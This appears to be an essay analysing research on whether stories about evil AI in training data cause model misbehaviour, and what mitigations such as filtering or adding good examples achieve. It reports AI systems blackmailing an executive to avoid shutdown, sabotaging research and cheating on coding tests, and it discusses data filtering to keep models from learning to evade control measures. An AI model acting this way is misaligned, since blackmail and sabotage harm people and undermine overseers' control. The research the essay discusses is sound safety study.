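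Examples of good behavior had the largest effect, even on questions that matched none of the documents. Tice and colleagues point out that many of these documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option and then rejects it. The filtered model's training data contained hardly any AIs in such situations, so the model had little chance to learn why the harmful option was wrong.

### The model that improved on bad examples

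After all the models went through the same post-training as assistants, the one that had seen examples of AIs behaving badly throughout its earlier training gave harmful answers 27 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the default model. It also did better than the default model on the held-out questions and with every set of instructions the researchers tried. These results are evidence against the idea that stories about bad AIs simply make models bad.

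Tice and colleagues suggest that early bad examples may make the behaviour easier for post-training to correct, because the model has already learned a clear representation of it. Similarly, other researchers have found that models exposed to some offensive language early in training ended up safer. Timing may also matter, since the model given bad examples last was still worse than the default after post-training.

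But the result might also be a fluke. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and the researchers could afford only one of each kind. Their margins of error measure how much the answers varied with the wording and order of the options, not how much two models trained on the same recipe would differ. The model with bad examples had also started to improve before post-training, while it was still getting as many bad examples as before, and Tice and colleagues have no explanation for that.

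After post-training, the benefit of filtering shrank to between 4 and 10 points, depending on the instructions. The model with good examples kept most of its advantage, although its rate rose slightly.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a similar experiment with a much more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one version on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through math and coding problems, with no safety training.

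On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic tests, most of the differences disappeared. When the models had to act as agents, for example on coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three versions did about equally well on average. In conversation, the versions with good and bad documents usually scored about the same as each other and no worse than the version with neither.

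Blackmail was a partial exception. In a version of Anthropic's test, the model trained on good documents behaved better than the one trained on bad documents, but the bad documents didn't make the model blackmail more than it would have without them. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make a model more alert to AI misconduct. It calls the findings preliminary, and it used far fewer documents than Tice and colleagues did, so using more might have had a greater effect.

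### Why Claude blackmailed the executive

In May 2026 Anthropic offered an explanation of why Claude Opus 4 had so often resorted to blackmail in the company's tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possibilities. Anthropic's training in good conduct might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Claude might have learned it from other post-training, such as training to make it more capable. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

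Anthropic researchers concluded that gaps in Claude 4's safety training were largely responsible for the model's behavior in the blackmail test. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the test the model was acting as an agent. They think that, without relevant training, Claude treated the instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go.

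In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Safety training seems to have taught the model more about how an AI called Claude behaves than about how to behave under any name. The name may also have affected the results of the blackmail test, where the AI was called Alex. However, the model still misbehaved fairly often when it was called Claude.

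The case against the other two explanations is weaker. The researchers gave several versions of a smaller model more training by trial and error, using exercises designed to make a model harmless. All of them improved, including one with no special preparation, and the researchers took this as a sign that post-training wasn't the source of the problem. But the result is weak evidence of what months of training in coding and mathematics might do.

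The researchers then tried to change how Claude expected AIs to behave. They had a model write stories about AIs that act in accordance with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many described events no more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user. Some narrated the AI's thoughts as it set boundaries or dealt with its own mistakes. The stories, together with other documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

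Another set of experiments used example conversations instead of stories. Here the researchers measured the average rate of misconduct across three tests, covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime:

| Further training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | 3% |

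The AI behaved well in both sets of examples, so the improvement from 15 to 3 per cent seems to come from the explanations. The researchers got equally good results from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user has a moral dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Before this training, a model about to blackmail the executive called the act "an ethical gray area". Afterwards, one wrote that people should shut down an AI that is willing to blackmail them to avoid being shut down.

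Claude had recognised the moral objection before, but now it gave the objection enough weight to change its behaviour. Its pretraining still included the science fiction, so better post-training could largely undo whatever harm those stories had done.

### Was science fiction the cause?

Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction, but they did not test this. Anthropic was less specific on X, where it said it believed the blackmail came originally from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* reports that Anthropic also admitted in the post that its post-training at the time wasn't making the behaviour any better.

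Most headlines left out "most likely" and the gaps in post-training. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) put the fault on a literary genre. Leistner, in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, quotes the sentence about internet text but introduces it as a finding about fictional stories. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) is more careful than its headline and says it is hard to know whether the explanation is complete. But it suggests that Anthropic's new stories copied the blackmail test, which would have made the improvement much less interesting.

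Thubron reports in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* that Elon Musk replied to Anthropic, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, and added, "Maybe me too". Musk was joking, but his reply was a fair reading of Anthropic's post, because he and Yudkowsky have mostly warned about AI in essays, interviews and posts, which are all internet text that portrays AI as dangerous.

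Neither study separates fiction from other writing about AI. Tice and colleagues' filter removed news, research and novels together, and their artificial documents mixed science fiction with imitation journalism. To separate them, somebody would have to train two more models, one without fiction about AI and one without non-fiction about it. At Tice and colleagues' prices this would cost about $70,000. They already have the rates for a model with both kinds of text (45 per cent) and a model with neither (31 per cent). These invented results show what the two missing models might reveal:

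| Possible finding | Without AI fiction | Without AI non-fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction does most of the harm | 33% | 43% |
| Non-fiction does most of the harm | 43% | 33% |
| Either kind is enough by itself | 45% | 45% |

All three findings are compatible with everything published so far. If the last is true, a developer could remove every robot novel from the training text and see no improvement, because the remaining research papers and news reports would have the same effect.

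The success of Anthropic's good stories doesn't settle the question either, because they would help under both explanations. Claude may have learned from HAL that AIs fight for their survival, or it may just never have learned what an office assistant should do when it discovers an affair.

Claude also had examples of blackmail from stories without AI. Many thrillers about people involve a secret affair, a deadline and a compromising email. A model that had never read about an evil machine could still continue such a plot with a threat, because human characters do. Tice and colleagues' filtered model had seen almost nothing about AI, yet it chose the harmful answer in 31 per cent of the matched questions.

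Fiction probably contributes something, since it makes up much of what people have written about AI and some of that writing seems to affect models. But the evidence for the gap in safety training as a cause is stronger, because filling the gap nearly eliminated the blackmail.

### Changing what models learn from

Nobody can remove such stories from the internet, but developers could filter them out of the training text. According to Transformer, filtering only works if it catches roughly 90 per cent of the harmful examples. Developers could instead label stories as good or bad during training, which might let the model recognise a bad story that nobody had labelled. The science fiction writer who commented on the article objected that a model can't understand how to be good without understanding how to be bad. The results support him to some extent, since the filtered model did much worse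 than the model that had seen AIs face temptation and resist it.

Filtering training data is more useful for keeping models from learning how to evade security measures. Alek Westover of Redwood Research argues that developers should remove discussions of the measures they use to control AI, because a model that had to work out for itself how to get round them would be more likely to make a mistake and get caught.

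Adding good examples looks more promising and requires few resources. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them only at the end of training, so a developer could improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Their models lost between 2 and 4 percentage points on tests of general ability. The method also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault such as insecure code makes a model behave badly in general.

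It is also unclear whether the good examples should be stories. Tice and colleagues tried more than 5,000 works of fiction about admirable AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. They also tried nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both sets did far worse than the documents about specific temptations. The researchers suspect that the stories contain too much plot and scenery, and that a small model can't apply a lesson from *Huckleberry Finn* to a decision about its own successor. The documents that worked also resembled the test more closely, which may be the main reason for their success. Anthropic's stories did help, but its models were much more capable and its stories followed a detailed account of the character it wanted.

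In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) makes a broader case for such stories. He compares developers to parents who tell their toddlers about every bad decision in human history and only occasionally about something going right. He argues that models have an "imagination diet" and need examples of values in use as well as a list of values. Anthropic's results with explanations give his argument some support. But the comparison with children works less well than he suggests, because the stories people tell children are full of wolves, witches and wicked stepmothers. Children seem to learn from these stories partly because a character faces the danger and behaves well.

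A developer can also leave the stories alone and try to persuade the model that they don't describe it. Anthropic takes this approach in the constitution it published in January 2026, asking Claude to see itself as a new kind of entity that can differ from the stereotypes and stories about AI. This should help only as far as the model sees itself as Claude, and Kutasov and colleagues found that it doesn't do so completely. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers about its values when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

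### Should authors write differently?

Some readers of *AI 2027* told its authors that they shouldn't have published it, in case it caused the disaster it describes. The AI Futures Project replied that one more story is "a drop in the ocean", and some arithmetic bears this out. A novel of 100,000 words comes to roughly 130,000 tokens. As a share of the 500 billion tokens of web text in Tice and colleagues' experiment, that is

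130,000 ÷ 500,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00000026

or about one part in four million. The bad examples that they added throughout training were equal in length to about 42,000 such novels, and the resulting model ended up better behaved than the default one. The smaller set of documents that did lasting harm was still equal to nearly 4,000 novels, and it did so because the researchers saved it for the end. Novelists have no say in when a developer uses their books.

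The calculation slightly understates the effect of famous works. *2001* is a single film, but reviews, essays, jokes and encyclopedia articles have repeated HAL's story many thousands of times. An author can't know in advance which story will spread that widely.

The group's other main argument is that post-training matters far more than pretraining. Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant that Anthropic trained it to be, and it expresses the company's interest in animal welfare, which fictional robots rarely do. One reader objected that a model might still fall back on characters from its pretraining in situations that post-training didn't cover. This is very close to Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail, so the group seems to have been too dismissive of it. The group's practical conclusion still holds, though. If the stories turn out to be harmful, a few companies can clean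 their training data much more easily than they could persuade everybody to stop writing about dangerous AI.

Asking writers to stop telling these stories would also suppress some useful warnings, and the dangers would remain even if no model ever read about them. AI researchers may have the most reason to be careful. In the clearest accidental case so far, transcripts of a named model behaving deceptively later became training text for its successor. Researchers who publish such transcripts, unlike novelists, can reasonably be asked to mark them clearly so that developers can leave them out of training data.
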